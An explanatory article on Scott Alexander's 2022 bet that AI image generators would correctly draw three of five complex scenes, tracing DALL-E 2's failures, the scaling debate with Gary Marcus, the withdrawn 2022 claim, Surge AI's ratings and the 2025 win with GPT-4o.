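# Scott Alexander's 2022 bet on whether AI image generators would follow complex prompts

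## What did Alexander and Vitor bet on, and why did they disagree?

In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander bet a commenter, Vitor, $100 that within three years an AI image generator would correctly draw at least three of five complex scenes. He announced in September 2022 that he had won, withdrew the claim after outside raters disagreed, and won in mid-2025. They disagreed about scaling, which means improving a model by adding parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), training data and computing power, without a fundamentally new design. Alexander expected scaling to fix the mistakes image generators were making in 2022, while Vitor thought those mistakes had a much deeper cause.

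### What DALL-E 2 got wrong

An image generator produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. OpenAI's DALL-E 2 was new in the spring of 2022. Alexander was still on the waiting list, so he borrowed a friend's access and tried to design a twelve-part stained-glass window on the virtues of rationality. *A Guide To Asking Robots To Design Stained Glass Windows*, on Astral Codex Ten, describes the attempt.

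DALL-E 2 mostly handled simple requests. It drew the astronomer Tycho Brahe beautifully on his own, but when Alexander added Brahe's pet moose, stained glass became an object in the picture instead of its style. When he replaced the moose with a reindeer, DALL-E 2 gave Brahe a red and white cap and made the scene look more like Christmas. To represent the virtue of scholarship, Alexander asked for Alexandra Elbakyan, who founded the pirate library of research papers Sci-Hub, standing in a library with Sci-Hub's mascot, a raven with a key in its mouth. DALL-E 2 put a window in the library instead of making the picture stained glass, drew Elbakyan as something like a Goth Hermione Granger, and never included the key.

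DALL-E 2 lacked compositionality here, the ability to build the meaning of a whole from its parts and their arrangement. "A horse riding an astronaut" has the same words as "an astronaut riding a horse", but their order changes who is on top. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of large neural networks, had used that reversal in a 2022 essay about Google's image generator Imagen. Looking back on it in *Image generation*, Marcus explained that understanding an unusual phrase takes more than statistical matching.

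In Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, Alexander gave a cleaner example than the raven, a prompt for a red sphere on a blue cube, with a yellow pyramid to the right and a green table under everything. DALL-E 2 included most of the requested elements and put the sphere on top of the cube more often than chance would predict, but it lost track of how the words related to each other. Surge AI, a data-labeling company whose workers later rated pictures for the bet, had similar trouble with a prompt for a red cat sitting on a blue dog while a black pig flew overhead. None of the dogs was blue, only one cat was red, and the sky had birds and planes instead of a pig. Surge compared DALL-E 2 to a "bag-of-words model", which registers which words occur but ignores their order.

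Alexander didn't think these problems were inherent to AI art. He guessed that "a slightly better language model" would solve most of them, and that letting the generator look at reference pictures would solve the rest. He expected such problems to disappear after "a few months of future research".

### From an objection to a bet

Vitor objected in the comments on Astral Codex Ten. He thought DALL-E 2 struggled because understanding some language requires "an actual internal world model", a representation of objects and how they relate, which it lacked. He saw the same failing in text generators, which he thought did well only on vague requests that left them plenty of room, such as requests for poetry or fanciful stories. "Truly solving this issue seems AI-complete to me," he wrote, meaning about as hard as building general intelligence, and he offered to bet on it.

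Vitor also distrusted Alexander's optimism because Alexander had predicted two years earlier that language models would have 100 trillion parameters by roughly 2022. Alexander answered that he had labeled the prediction irresponsible at the time, and that models with 10 trillion now existed. After asking around, Vitor objected that those models' parameter counts were misleading, because they weren't dense networks like OpenAI's GPT series (a dense network uses all its parameters on every input). Alexander held to his main position, saying that almost every flaw people had called "AGI-complete" in GPT-3 had gone away in newer models, and that "you really do just need scale."

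His first offer was $100 on the raven picture alone, to be achieved before 2025. Vitor took some time to consider whether this was a good operationalization, that is, whether it turned their vague disagreement into a test of the thing he cared about. He came back asking for three out of five, with prompts of similar complexity drawn from different domains and stacking their concepts in different ways. His off-the-cuff example was two interacting objects with two relevant properties each. Alexander then wrote five prompts, each naming a style and a scene:

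1. Stained glass: a woman in a library, and on her shoulder a raven with a key in its mouth
2. Oil painting: a man in a factory looking at a cat wearing a top hat
3. Digital art: a child riding through a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail
4. 3D render: an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick
5. Pixel art: a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball

None of these prompts is quite as complex as Vitor's example. The fox and the basketball have only one property each, lipstick and color. The prompts are hard because people wear lipstick and top hats far more often than animals do, so the more likely picture is usually a wrong one.

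On June 1, 2025, if either man could get access to the best image generator, or persuade someone with access to help, they would give it all five prompts and generate ten images for each, the number DALL-E 2 produced in 2022. Alexander would decide which generator was best. A prompt passed if at least one of its ten images had the scene correct "in every particular", and Alexander needed three passes to win. The loser would pay $100, and Alexander would announce the result on his blog whether he won or lost.

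If Alexander and Vitor disagreed about the result, Gwern, a pseudonymous writer known for his essays on scaling, would judge. If Gwern declined, Cassander would replace him, and if he declined too, they would work something out. If a company kept the best model private, they would look at its public demonstrations, which Alexander assumed would be rigged. No money would change hands unless they could agree from those demonstrations that one of them was obviously right. The terms didn't cover a model that refused to draw people, which caused trouble within three months.

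The stake was $100, according to both the original exchange and Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, written after the bet ended. Surge AI's figure of $3,000 for Alexander's possible winnings is unsourced and looks like a mistake.

The pass mark was lenient about failed pictures but strict about details. Alexander would still win if the generator got nine pictures out of ten wrong and failed two prompts completely, but an otherwise perfect picture of the llama would fail if the bell was in the wrong place. The prompts were also open to some interpretation. One reader asked whether a picture would count if it followed a grammatical but odd reading, such as the man wearing the top hat or the child having the tail. The written terms didn't cover this.

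DALL-E 2 scored zero out of five. It came closest with a picture of a farmer standing in front of a cathedral, which Alexander refused to count because the farmer was supposed to be inside. In the fox pictures, the lipstick tended to be on the astronaut, and one image merged the two into a single creature.

### Rerunning Marcus's old prompts

Alexander took the bet mostly because of a repeating pattern he saw in past AI progress, which he described in Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*. In his account, a new AI does amazing things, then somebody, "usually Gary Marcus", shows that it fails at trivial tasks and argues that those tasks take true intelligence. A bigger model then does those tasks, and the critics move on to slightly harder ones.

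Alexander could check this against two of Marcus's lists. In January 2020, Marcus had published a set of prompts that GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 text generator, got wrong. When a prompt described putting two trophies on a table and adding another, GPT-2 gave the total as five. When a prompt said the speaker grew up in Mykonos, it said the speaker was fluent in Creole. Alexander gave nine of the failed prompts to the latest version of GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, and counted between five and seven correct answers, depending on how strictly they were graded. He kept Marcus's exact wording, and also tried a similar example each time in case OpenAI had fixed the published ones by hand.

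Alexander blamed some of the remaining failures on the prompts. The newer model still had a person from Trenton, New Jersey, speaking fluent Spanish, which he found sensible because Americans don't tell each other in English that they speak fluent English. When he rephrased the prompt to be about the person's first language, the model answered "English." His explanation seems right for the Trenton prompt, but it doesn't account for the model's claim that a broken water bottle still held a third of a liter after all the water came out.

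The second list came from an August 2020 article in *MIT Technology Review* by Marcus and Ernest Davis, a specialist in commonsense reasoning. In its best-known example, someone with a bad cold adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it, and GPT-3 continues, "You are now dead." Alexander retested six of GPT-3's failures on the newer version. He judged four answers clearly right and gave half a mark to one about a lawyer who wears a bathing suit to court, for 4.5 out of 6.

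He extrapolated from this that in a year or two OpenAI would release a DALL-E 3, much larger and "otherwise basically no different", that would solve all of DALL-E 2's problems. He said this wouldn't refute Marcus, because a programmer could also stop ELIZA, a primitive early chatbot, from starting over when someone said "Hello" mid-conversation, without giving it anything like human intelligence.

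In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus accepted that the chance of a correct answer on any given example had risen, at least from GPT-2 to GPT-3, but denied that this affected his argument. The *Technology Review* article had grouped its failures by type, including physical reasoning, social reasoning and keeping track of objects, and Marcus asked whether anyone would seriously claim that a model had solved any of these. He thought newer models matched more patterns because they had seen more text, but they still lacked "cognitive models of the world", and anyone who tried could still make them fail. He added that outsiders couldn't know whether OpenAI had put his published examples in its secret training data. He offered Alexander a separate bet that, given a day of unrestricted access to GPT-4, which didn't exist yet, he and Davis would find many failures in physical, temporal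 and causal reasoning.

Davis pointed out that Alexander had retested only prompts that the old model got wrong, so he could detect improvement but not deterioration. This flaw is serious because the models' output is partly random, so even an unchanged model would pass some of the prompts it had failed before.

So Davis and Marcus (2022) returned to the full set of examples in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*. In 2020 they had tested about 80 distinct examples, nearly all at two different settings, for a total of 157 runs. On June 7, 2022 they reported one run each of 80 examples on the public version of GPT-3. They counted an answer as flawed if it was far-fetched but not absolutely wrong, or if it had a serious fault of style.

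In 2020, GPT-3 succeeded in 71 of the 157 runs (45%), failed in 70 (45%), and gave flawed answers in 16 (10%). In 2022, it succeeded in 40 of the 80 runs (50%), failed in 32 (40%), and gave flawed answers in 8 (10%).

Some answers had become worse. Asked how many frogs are on a log after two of the six there leave and three more join, the 2020 model gave the correct answer, seven, while the 2022 model gave five. On the grape juice prompt, Alexander had received a clearly correct answer, but Davis and Marcus got one they marked as flawed.

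This is better evidence than Alexander's six prompts, and it shows much less progress. A rise of five percentage points on 80 examples is four more correct answers, which could easily be luck. But the marking was strict. One response about eating soup without a spoon failed only because it suggested asking the waiter for a fork. Davis and Marcus noted that bizarre answers had become rarer and errors subtler, an improvement that doesn't show up in a three-way tally.

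After GPT-4 came out in 2023, a reader of Alexander's post gave it all fifteen prompts Alexander had retested, asking for answers of fifty words or less, and it got them all right. The prompts had been public for years, so some of this success could come from data contamination, which is when a model's training data includes the test items and it can pass without having the general skill. Another user reworded a couple of the prompts and got equally good answers, which is weak evidence against pure memorization. The fifteen prompts were still a list of old failures, with the bias Davis had complained about, though lucky retries can't easily explain a perfect score. Alexander was right on the narrow question of whether the next model or two would fix particular published mistakes.

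### The argument over scaling

Alexander turned down the GPT-4 bet because he also expected GPT-4 to fail at many things. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, his second essay of the exchange on Astral Codex Ten, he said his main point had been that the next update would fix most of DALL-E's specific minor problems. He doubted that Marcus wanted to argue otherwise. If so, Alexander's bet with Vitor tested a claim that Marcus mostly didn't dispute. Alexander and Marcus disagreed about whether scaling would stop improving AI before it reached human-level reasoning.

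Alexander's first argument was about size. GPT-2 had roughly 1 billion parameters and GPT-3 roughly 100 billion. He put the human brain at 100 trillion, but warned that nobody knows how to make the comparison. By those figures, GPT-2 was 100,000 times smaller than a brain and reasoned badly, while GPT-3 was 1,000 times smaller and reasoned noticeably better. He couldn't see how anyone could conclude from this that a brain-sized system would fail. He supposed, for illustration, that GPT-2 could solve 20% of all the reasoning problems one might set a human, and GPT-3 could solve 40%. Since Marcus agreed that each generation did better than the last, Alexander asked what would stop a later one from reaching 100%.

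The brain figure is weak evidence, as Alexander more or less admitted. But his argument relies only on the claim that we can't infer much about a much larger system from the failures of a small, improving one, so the figure doesn't have to be accurate.

Marcus treated GPT-3's absurd mistakes as a sign that it had no world-model. Alexander's second argument was that humans make absurd mistakes too. He put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who scored 73% to GPT-3's 63%, which led him to ask whether she had a world-model, though one child is only anecdotal evidence. He also cited the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria, who told Uzbek peasants that all bears are white where there is always snow, and that there is always snow in Novaya Zemlya. When asked what color the bears there were, one man said he had seen only black bears and wouldn't talk about what he hadn't seen.

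Alexander argued that logical reasoning grows out of pattern-matching rather than being a separate faculty. He thought the brain starts by predicting patterns and builds up layers of abstraction to predict them better, until some of the layers come to look like formal logic. World-modeling would then be the deepest form of pattern-matching, and a large enough network might develop it without anyone designing it in. He drew support from the brain's plasticity, since one region can often take over from another that dies. He also thought evolution had enough time between apes and humans to enlarge the brain, but too little to produce a new architecture. He put himself "close to 50-50" on the question and objected that Marcus seemed to regard it as settled.

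He closed with five forecasts:

- Before 2030 a deep-learning language model will be significantly better than those of 2022, by Marcus's own admission: 97%.
- Before 2030 one will make few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning: 66%.
- The first system that most people accept as artificial general intelligence (AGI) will descend in some important way from the deep learning behind GPT-3: 90%.
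- It will do so without a paradigm shift toward neurosymbolic design, in which engineers deliberately combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules: 66%.
- It will need no further paradigm shift of any kind, apart from necessities such as sensors and a longer memory for text: 40%.

In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus first complained that Alexander had made him sound as though he claimed proof. He said he had called the failures of very large models evidence, and a reason to look seriously at alternatives. (Alexander's essay had said that Marcus took GPT's failures to "prove" statistical AI a dead end; it now reads "provide evidence".) Marcus also pointed out that others shared his view. Yann LeCun, Meta's leading AI researcher and usually his opponent, agreed that scale alone was unlikely to be enough. The 442-author paper on BIG-bench, a large collection of tests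 for language models, had appeared that same week. It reported that some abilities improved with size and others didn't, and concluded that progress would take new approaches as well as scale.

He thought the forecasts about practical reasoning and about descent from GPT-3 were too loosely worded to bet on. A system that was half language model and half symbolic database might count as a descendant of GPT-3, and both sides would claim the win. He thought the whole discussion was about the two forecasts on paradigm shifts. He put the chance that AI needs some kind of shift at 90%, against the 60% implied by Alexander's numbers, and the chance that it needs symbol manipulation at 80%, against 34%. The 34% is an upper limit on Alexander's estimate, because it also includes the cases in which AGI doesn't descend from GPT-3's kind of deep learning at all.

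Marcus accepted both as bets. He also promised to post a YouTube video admitting he had been wrong if a "GPT-10" that was just like GPT-3, only bigger, could read whole novels, watch whole movies and answer subtle questions about the characters' motives.

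## Had Alexander already won by September 2022?

Three months into the three-year bet, Alexander prematurely announced that he had won. He needed three correct pictures, but of the three he had, one was good, one was arguable, and one didn't fit its prompt.

### The September claim

By then there were four image generators newer than DALL-E 2, and Alexander had managed to get his prompts into three of them. Astral Codex Ten gives these scores:

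- Imagen (Google, May 2022): 3 out of 5
- Parti (Google, June 2022): 2 out of 5
- Stable Diffusion (Stability AI, August 2022): 0 out of 5

He forgot to test the fourth, Midjourney. A reader with a subscription tried the prompts and reported that it failed all of them.

Parti drew a third scene correctly in its eleventh image, but the bet allowed only ten. One more attempt would have let it match Imagen's score, which suggests that luck mattered a good deal for both. Alexander also chose Imagen after seeing how the others did. The terms let him choose the generator, but one reader argued that he should then run the prompts again on Imagen alone. That would have been a fairer test, since the best of several scores is partly due to luck. Read literally, the terms didn't allow an early win, because they set the test for June 1, 2025. Alexander could claim at most that the result was no longer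 in doubt.

Google kept both of its generators private. Alexander wrote in *Open Thread 242* that he had begged around for somebody to run his prompts. Eventually a Google employee got permission from their bosses, ran the prompts exactly as he requested, and sent back ten images for each.

Google's trust-and-safety rules stopped Imagen from drawing human beings, so the prompts were changed to describe a robot in a factory, a robot child on a llama and a robot farmer instead of people. The system still flagged a surprising number of these harmless requests as violations.

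Alexander thought Imagen had probably been this good before he made the bet. Google announced it in May, Alexander made the bet in June, and it then took three months to find someone to run the prompts. Millière (2022), who organized a workshop on compositionality with Marcus that summer, discussed Imagen on May 24 and dated its release to the day before. Alexander had said in his stained-glass essay that some of the larger models might already have fixed DALL-E 2's problems.

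One reader suspected that engineers who followed the blog had deliberately trained Imagen on the five prompts. That is unlikely, because Google published its paper on Imagen, with sample pictures, before the bet existed. However, outsiders couldn't check whether the employee ran the same version in September.

### Surge's raters

Many readers rejected the claim, and the argument grew until Edwin Chen of Surge AI gave his company's raters four tasks to test it. Some raters guessed the prompts from the pictures alone. Some drew their own robot farmers in cathedrals to show what a correct picture might look like. Ten judged whether each picture matched its prompt. Twenty compared Imagen's pictures with ones that Surge had made by giving DALL-E 2 the same prompts. They used a five-point scale and didn't know which generator had made which set.

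The guessing task, which Surge presented as a bit of fun, is a useful check because someone who has read that there's a bell on the llama's tail will look for a bell and may convince themselves they see one.

The raters almost certainly saw only the pictures on Alexander's blog, since Surge remarked more than once that he might have sharper copies. He had published four of the ten images for each prompt, always including the one he thought best, and later said the other six didn't change much. The raters might have preferred a llama he left out, but he had good reason to publish his strongest images, so the selection probably didn't deprive him of a pass.

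| Scene | Alexander's verdict | Ten raters on Imagen's accuracy | Twenty raters' preference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cat in a top hat | Pass | Pass: 9 of 10 approved the best image, 7 of 10 approved two others | Imagen, slightly |
| Llama with a bell | Pass | Split: 5 of 10 approved the best image | Imagen |
| Farmer with a basketball | Pass | Fail | DALL-E 2, slightly |
| Raven with a key | Fail | Fail | Imagen |
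| Fox in lipstick | Fail | Fail | DALL-E 2 |

### The cat

The cat picture is Alexander's best case. Imagen put the top hat on the cat, and the remaining doubts were about the setting and where the robot was looking. In the guesses Surge published, nobody mentioned a factory, and one rater placed the scene on a talent-show stage. Nobody described the robot as looking at the cat either, and the writer of Surge's report thought it was looking toward the top left corner. The raters who voted against the cat pictures made similar complaints, and one added that the best image didn't look like an oil painting. A strict judge could fail the picture for not being right in "every particular", but nine out of ten raters accepted it, so not counting it would be a strange reading of the bet.

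The prompt "a man in a factory looking at a cat wearing a top hat" is ambiguous, because either the man or the cat could be wearing the hat. Readers compared it to Groucho Marx's joke about shooting an elephant in his pajamas. The fox prompt is also ambiguous, because the astronaut could be the one wearing lipstick. The llama prompt avoids this problem because children don't have tails.

Most people can guess that Alexander meant the cat to wear the hat, because a list of silly scenes makes the silly reading more likely. But the sentence also allows the man to wear it, so an image with the hat on the man is weaker evidence of a problem with compositionality than it looks. The ambiguity also affected Surge's comparison. One rater wrote that DALL-E 2 had done much better if the robot was meant to wear the hat, and Imagen if the cat was.

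Replacing the man with a robot also made generators much less likely to put the hat on the wrong figure, as several readers argued, because robots in top hats are much rarer than men in top hats. A few readers ran small tests. One generated eight pictures of the robot version with DALL-E, and the hat ended up on the robot in all eight. Another used DALL-E mini, a much less sophisticated generator, and split the prompt into short sentences so that only the cat could be wearing the hat. Two of the nine pictures with a robot were correct, while all nine with a man put the hat on him.

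These samples are tiny and come from generators other than Imagen, but they suggest that the prompt was easier after the swap, though still difficult. Imagen did something DALL-E 2 couldn't reliably do, but on an easier version of the prompt that Vitor had accepted.

### The llama

The answer depends on whether the llama has a bell on its tail. Imagen's best picture had an object near the llama's rear that Alexander took for this bell. Five of the ten raters agreed. The others thought it was a globe, couldn't tell whether it was attached to the llama or in the robot's hand, or thought the robot looked more like a teenager than a child. In another picture, raters saw the bell on the llama's rump. The raters who tried to guess the prompt saw a bell around the neck and a bell hanging from the snout, but never one on the tail.

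Readers of the blog had the same trouble. One pointed out that a rump isn't a tail, and that the llama's actual tail was visible with nothing on it. Another noticed that the llama had become partly robotic. That is a real compositional error, because the image generator gave the animal a property that belonged to its rider. DALL-E 2 had made the same kind of mistake when it merged the fox and the astronaut.

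Surge listed the llama among Imagen's successes but called it arguable, which is about right for a five-five vote. I don't think a tie is enough under these terms. The bell's position was the difficult part of the prompt, and a picture that leaves half its viewers unsure whether there is a bell on the tail isn't correct in every particular. Alexander later took much the same view, describing the closest candidate as "more of a globe" in a 2025 Astral Codex Ten post.

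### The farmer

This was the weakest of the three, and Alexander seems to have known it. He counted the prompt as a pass only if readers accepted the last picture as "sort of an attempt at a robot farmer" because of its little hat. He argued that the bet had never asked for a robot, and he thought Imagen would have drawn farmers as well as it drew robots if he had been able to ask for a plain farmer.

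This point has some merit. Farmers in pictures are nearly always people, so the word "farmer" may have little influence once "robot" is also in the prompt. The substitution probably made the farmer harder to draw, even though it made the cat easier. One reader defended the picture, arguing that the bet was about composition, not drawing farmers. Others answered that if nothing in a picture marks the figure as a farmer, the generator hasn't followed that part of the prompt. They didn't think the hat was enough, and one said the figure looked more like a Jewish man holding a cup of coffee.

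Even if we excuse the missing farmer, the picture has other problems that the switch to a robot doesn't explain. The raters didn't think the robot was inside a cathedral, and most of the basketballs looked orange to them. Several of those who guessed at the prompt noticed that the ball hovered above the robot's hand instead of resting in it, and one also described the robot as having a sword.

It may not fully explain the missing farmer either. Surge's DALL-E 2 pictures also had to combine a robot with a farmer, and some raters found those robots more farmer-like. Most of those pictures had plants in the background. Other raters saw no farmer in either set, so I don't consider this strong evidence. But Alexander was clearly more lenient here than in the same announcement's assessment of DALL-E 2, which got no credit for showing an actual farmer in front of the cathedral.

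### How much better was Imagen?

Alexander conceded the other two prompts but thought they showed improvement. In the library scene, Imagen at least made the whole picture look like stained glass. The raters preferred its picture to DALL-E 2's, mainly because DALL-E 2 had turned the robot into a raven. But Imagen's picture was still far from matching the prompt. The raven sat on the robot's head, and the raters who guessed at the prompt took the key for a cane, an umbrella or a donut.

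His other example of improvement looks wrong. He said that Imagen, unlike DALL-E 2, at least recognized that the fox should have the lipstick. But the raters couldn't find any lipstick on Imagen's foxes, and DALL-E 2 had put lipstick on a few of its own. Surge said a sharper copy might show lipstick on Imagen's. The prompt would still have failed, because most raters also thought the picture wasn't quite a 3D render.

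Overall, the raters preferred Imagen on three prompts and DALL-E 2 on two. That margin is surprisingly narrow, given that Alexander had scored DALL-E 2 at zero. It doesn't directly contradict his scores, because the raters compared whole sets of pictures, including their style, while the bet counted only the best picture in each set, so a generator could lose on most of its images and still pass. But if Imagen had been much better at following complicated prompts, I would have expected the raters to notice it more consistently.

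Surge concluded that the bet should continue. It also predicted that future models would soon get all five prompts right, and offered to raise the stakes. Many of the readers who rejected Alexander's claim agreed that he would win eventually. A commenter who identified himself as Emad from Stability AI expected models to get all five right within three to six months.

### Vitor's answer

In a reply under the announcement, Vitor disputed the farmer and the llama, and said the only unambiguous bell was in the robot's hand. He did not object to the cat. His count therefore matched that of Surge's raters.

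He was "kind of sympathetic" to the use of robots but had two worries. Robots bring fewer associations than people do, which is the point readers made about the top hat. They also give the generator more latitude, because we accept a robot that holds a basketball in a way no human hand could. He suggested agreeing on new prompts to get around the problem.

In 2025, Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that he and Vitor had agreed to let robots stand in for humans. But at the time of the announcement, Vitor hadn't agreed to that, and Alexander himself described the robots as outside the original bet.

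Vitor admitted he felt he was only "dragging out the inevitable for a few months". He also thought he had been too generous in letting one correct image out of ten count as a pass, but was willing to keep that term. He said the pictures had changed his mind a fair amount, but not his fundamental view.

### Marcus and Google

Marcus took the announcement as a publicity success for Google. In *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley's Sharpest Minds?*, Marcus (2022) accused the company of giving a friendly journalist exclusive access while keeping skeptical scientists out. He had repeatedly asked Google to give the scientific community access to Imagen and had received no answer. Tristan Thrush, lead author of the Winoground test, had publicly offered to help Google run it. The test checks whether a model can match pictures to captions that use the same words in a different order. After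 almost four months, Thrush was still waiting for a reply. Marcus guessed that Google had tried the test privately and failed, but his only evidence was Google's silence.

Marcus compared the episode to Clever Hans, a horse famous in 1904 for seeming to do arithmetic. When asked for 12 plus 13, Hans stamped his foot 25 times, stopping when he saw his trainer, who knew the answer, tense up. The trainer didn't realize he was giving a cue and sincerely believed Hans could add, and Marcus thought Alexander had the same will to believe. Marcus also criticized the five-prompt test on statistical grounds.

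Alexander denied the charge against Google in his next round of blog announcements. He wrote that the company "had no part in this" and that any fault was his own. He was insistent because he was grateful that Google sometimes granted requests from amateurs, and he worried that accusations of deception would make it stop. On Twitter he added that he had never had official access, and that a reader who worked at Google had asked to try the prompts for him.

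Alexander accepted that Marcus had made useful common-sense points about how sure anyone should be after five examples. But he stood by what he had actually written: that Imagen hadn't fully mastered compositionality, and that its pictures were "some evidence" that scaling and ordinary progress could improve it.

Alexander, unlike Marcus, was in a position to know who had approached whom, and his account doesn't fit the idea that Google recruited a friendly writer. But Marcus's complaint about access doesn't depend on that idea. Google had let an employee run a blogger's five prompts and hadn't answered researchers who wanted to run a 1,600-item test. Marcus printed Alexander's reply under his own article and pointed out that neither he nor Thrush had received "the same courtesy".

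### The retraction

Alexander accepted the verdict of Surge's raters, although Gwern was the agreed judge of the bet. He reported in *Open Thread 245* that most of the people surveyed thought one or two of the prompts had passed, whereas he had claimed three. He withdrew the claim, apologized to Vitor, and said he would look at the question again in or before 2025.

He also added the episode to Astral Codex Ten's public list of mistakes, in an entry dated October 8, 2022. Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022) dates its reading of the victory announcement September 13, so his claim of victory stood for less than four weeks.

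## How was the bet settled?

Alexander won on June 1, 2025, the bet's deadline, with pictures from OpenAI's GPT-4o. By then people had tried the five prompts on several newer generators, and forecasters had spent a year predicting the outcome of a version of the bet with an earlier deadline and a different judge.

### The 2023 forecasting question

In December 2022, about ten weeks after he withdrew his claim, Alexander published fifty questions about the coming year. He hoped they would become a common standard for comparing forecasters and forecasting sites. According to SSC Podcast (2022), Manifold and Metaculus had already agreed to use them. One question asked whether an image model would win his bet on compositionality in 2023 "to Edwin Chen's satisfaction".

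This wording gave Chen, the founder of Surge AI, the job the bet had given to Gwern. Naming an outsider made some sense, since Alexander could hardly rule on his own bet and Chen's raters had just resolved the September dispute. But a yes from Chen would have settled the forecasts without ending the bet, and a no didn't bind Alexander or Vitor. Forecasters also had to guess how strict Chen would be, not just how fast image generators would improve.

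Metaculus combines its users' probability estimates into a community forecast. Its question *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) opened on December 22, 2022, closed on December 31, 2023, and resolved No. The page lists 85 forecasters and a community forecast of 90%. Metaculus doesn't date that forecast, but because the question is closed, it is most likely the final one, from the end of December 2023.

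Alexander later cited a much lower figure, 62%. It almost certainly comes from Manifold, where users buy Yes or No shares with play money and the price serves as a probability. In *2023 prediction evaluations*, a review of his Manifold trades, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the price was 62% while the market was "waiting for the judge". That dates the price to around New Year, shortly before Chen's ruling. Users of both sites expected Alexander to win, but those on Metaculus were much more confident.

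Mowshowitz had bet on No in mid-February 2023, when he could trade at 71%. His main reason was Chen, and his advice was to "know thy judge". He agreed with Chen that Alexander hadn't won yet, but he thought Chen's real standard came from Surge's 2022 guessing task: whether people could work out the prompt from the picture. That is harder to meet than simply matching the prompt, since a viewer can easily overlook or misname a small detail that the generator drew correctly.

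He also tried the prompts himself on DALL-E 3, OpenAI's successor to DALL-E 2, making two pictures for each. He counted one clear pass and one borderline case. He thought more attempts might produce a pass on a third prompt but probably not on the other two.

### Surge's test in January 2024

Chen (2024) gave his ruling on January 8 in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*. Surge had made ten pictures for each prompt with each of DALL-E 3 and Midjourney, and five raters had judged the accuracy of each picture. The prompts no longer used robots in place of people, because these generators could draw people.

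DALL-E 3 passed two of the five prompts. Nine of its ten cat pictures were correct, and the tenth failed because the cat had no top hat. Two of the ten farmer pictures were correct, and the others failed mostly because the basketballs looked orange. For each of the other three prompts, none of the ten pictures was correct. The bell was never near the llama's tail, and the raven never had a key in its mouth or anywhere else on its body.

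Midjourney failed on all fifty pictures. Surge AI found that most of Midjourney's astronaut pictures merged the astronaut and the fox into one creature, and several of its cat pictures merged the man and the cat. One farmer picture had a basketball for a sun and trees growing out of basketballs.

The bet required at least one correct picture for three of the five prompts, so three correct pictures out of fifty could have been enough. DALL-E 3 produced eleven but fell short because nine were for the cat prompt, and the eleven covered fewer than three prompts.

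The result depended on the prompt for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick. In one picture the fox seemed to be wearing lipstick, but it wasn't clear that the astronaut was holding the fox. In another the astronaut was clearly holding the fox, but the lipstick was doubtful. If Chen had accepted either picture, DALL-E 3 would have passed its third prompt.

Chen admitted that people might dispute these two pictures, so he asked Surge workers who write detailed prompts for training image models to describe them without knowing the original prompt. He published two typical descriptions of each. For the first, both workers described the fox as floating near the astronaut, and one mentioned red lipstick. For the second, one worker saw what looked like a cherry popping out of the fox's mouth, and the other saw its tongue sticking out.

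Mowshowitz had worried about this kind of test, and it would be unfair to fail a picture because nobody mentioned a small detail. But these workers described something that conflicted with the prompt. An astronaut isn't holding a fox that is floating in front of him, and if people take the lipstick for a cherry or a tongue, the generator hasn't drawn it properly. The four descriptions Chen chose aren't much evidence, but they support his decision under the bet's strict terms. He also wasn't especially harsh elsewhere, since he passed the farmer even though he thought the red basketballs "could have been more obviously red".

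Many forecasters were furious. Astral Codex Ten quotes one who asked, "Is Edwin Chen an asshole?" and answered, "Clearly he is." Alexander was calmer at the time. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 311*, he reported the result in three sentences, saying that many people had thought the newest generators had won the bet but that Chen found them "not quite there". Chen still expected Alexander to win by 2025.

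### Imagen 3

The next candidate was a Google generator, probably Imagen 3. A member of a Discord chat group said it had passed in September 2024, but he hadn't posted the results publicly and couldn't remember all the details.

In December 2024 someone else posted a set of Imagen 3 pictures and scored it four out of five, marking only the raven as a failure because its composition had several mistakes. This test used four attempts per prompt instead of ten, and Google's filters blocked one of the cat pictures and at least one of the farmer pictures.

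Alexander later gave the same pictures three out of five. He and the outside grader both passed the cat, the farmer and the llama, which finally had a bell on its tail. Both failed the raven, which Alexander rejected because the picture wasn't stained glass. The grader had passed the fox, but Alexander failed it because he couldn't see any lipstick on it. He was stricter than a grader with no stake in the bet, which was a change from September 2022.

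Either score would have been enough to win, and Imagen 3 had used fewer than half the attempts the bet allowed. Alexander tried to get Chen to confirm the result but couldn't reach him, so he decided to "let the bet run out the clock". He didn't need Chen's confirmation, because Gwern was the judge, but waiting for the agreed date spared him another argument about an early victory.

### June 1, 2025

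On that day a reader ran the prompts on GPT-4o. Alexander scored the pictures five out of five and said that GPT-4o had produced them all on the first try. He also thought they matched the requested styles much better than earlier attempts. In retrospect he felt the judges had been right to reject the older generators, which he thought had been "blundering about" and getting some scenes right by coincidence.

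Gwern agreed that Alexander had "clearly won the bet". His only reservation was about the basketball, which he was "willing to call" red because of the picture's yellow tint. He was appealing to color constancy. People allow for the lighting when they judge an object's color, so they still see a red ball as red when yellowish light makes it look orange. Surge's raters had failed most of DALL-E 3's farmer images over the ball's color, so a stricter judge might have failed this one too.

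Readers had other complaints, mostly about details:

- **Raven:** The dark lines that should have been strips of metal between the panes of stained glass often didn't connect.
- **Cat:** The factory looked more like an old boiler room.
- **Fox:** It didn't have a proper snout.
- **Farmer:** The basketball was plainly orange.

Alexander could lose two prompts and still win, so at least three of these complaints would have to be right to change the result. The reader who criticized the stained glass and the snout still accepted the basketball and suggested a score of four out of five, and the one who doubted the factory agreed that Alexander had won. In *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus objected to the conclusions Alexander drew from the result but granted that he had a strong case on the bet itself.

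One reader was surprised that a generator had taken so long to pass clearly. He had thought FLUX.1, released in 2024, was just as good at compositionality, but it failed nearly all of the bet's prompts when he tried them in July 2025.

| Date of test | Generator | Scorer | Prompts passed, out of 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | Alexander | 0 |
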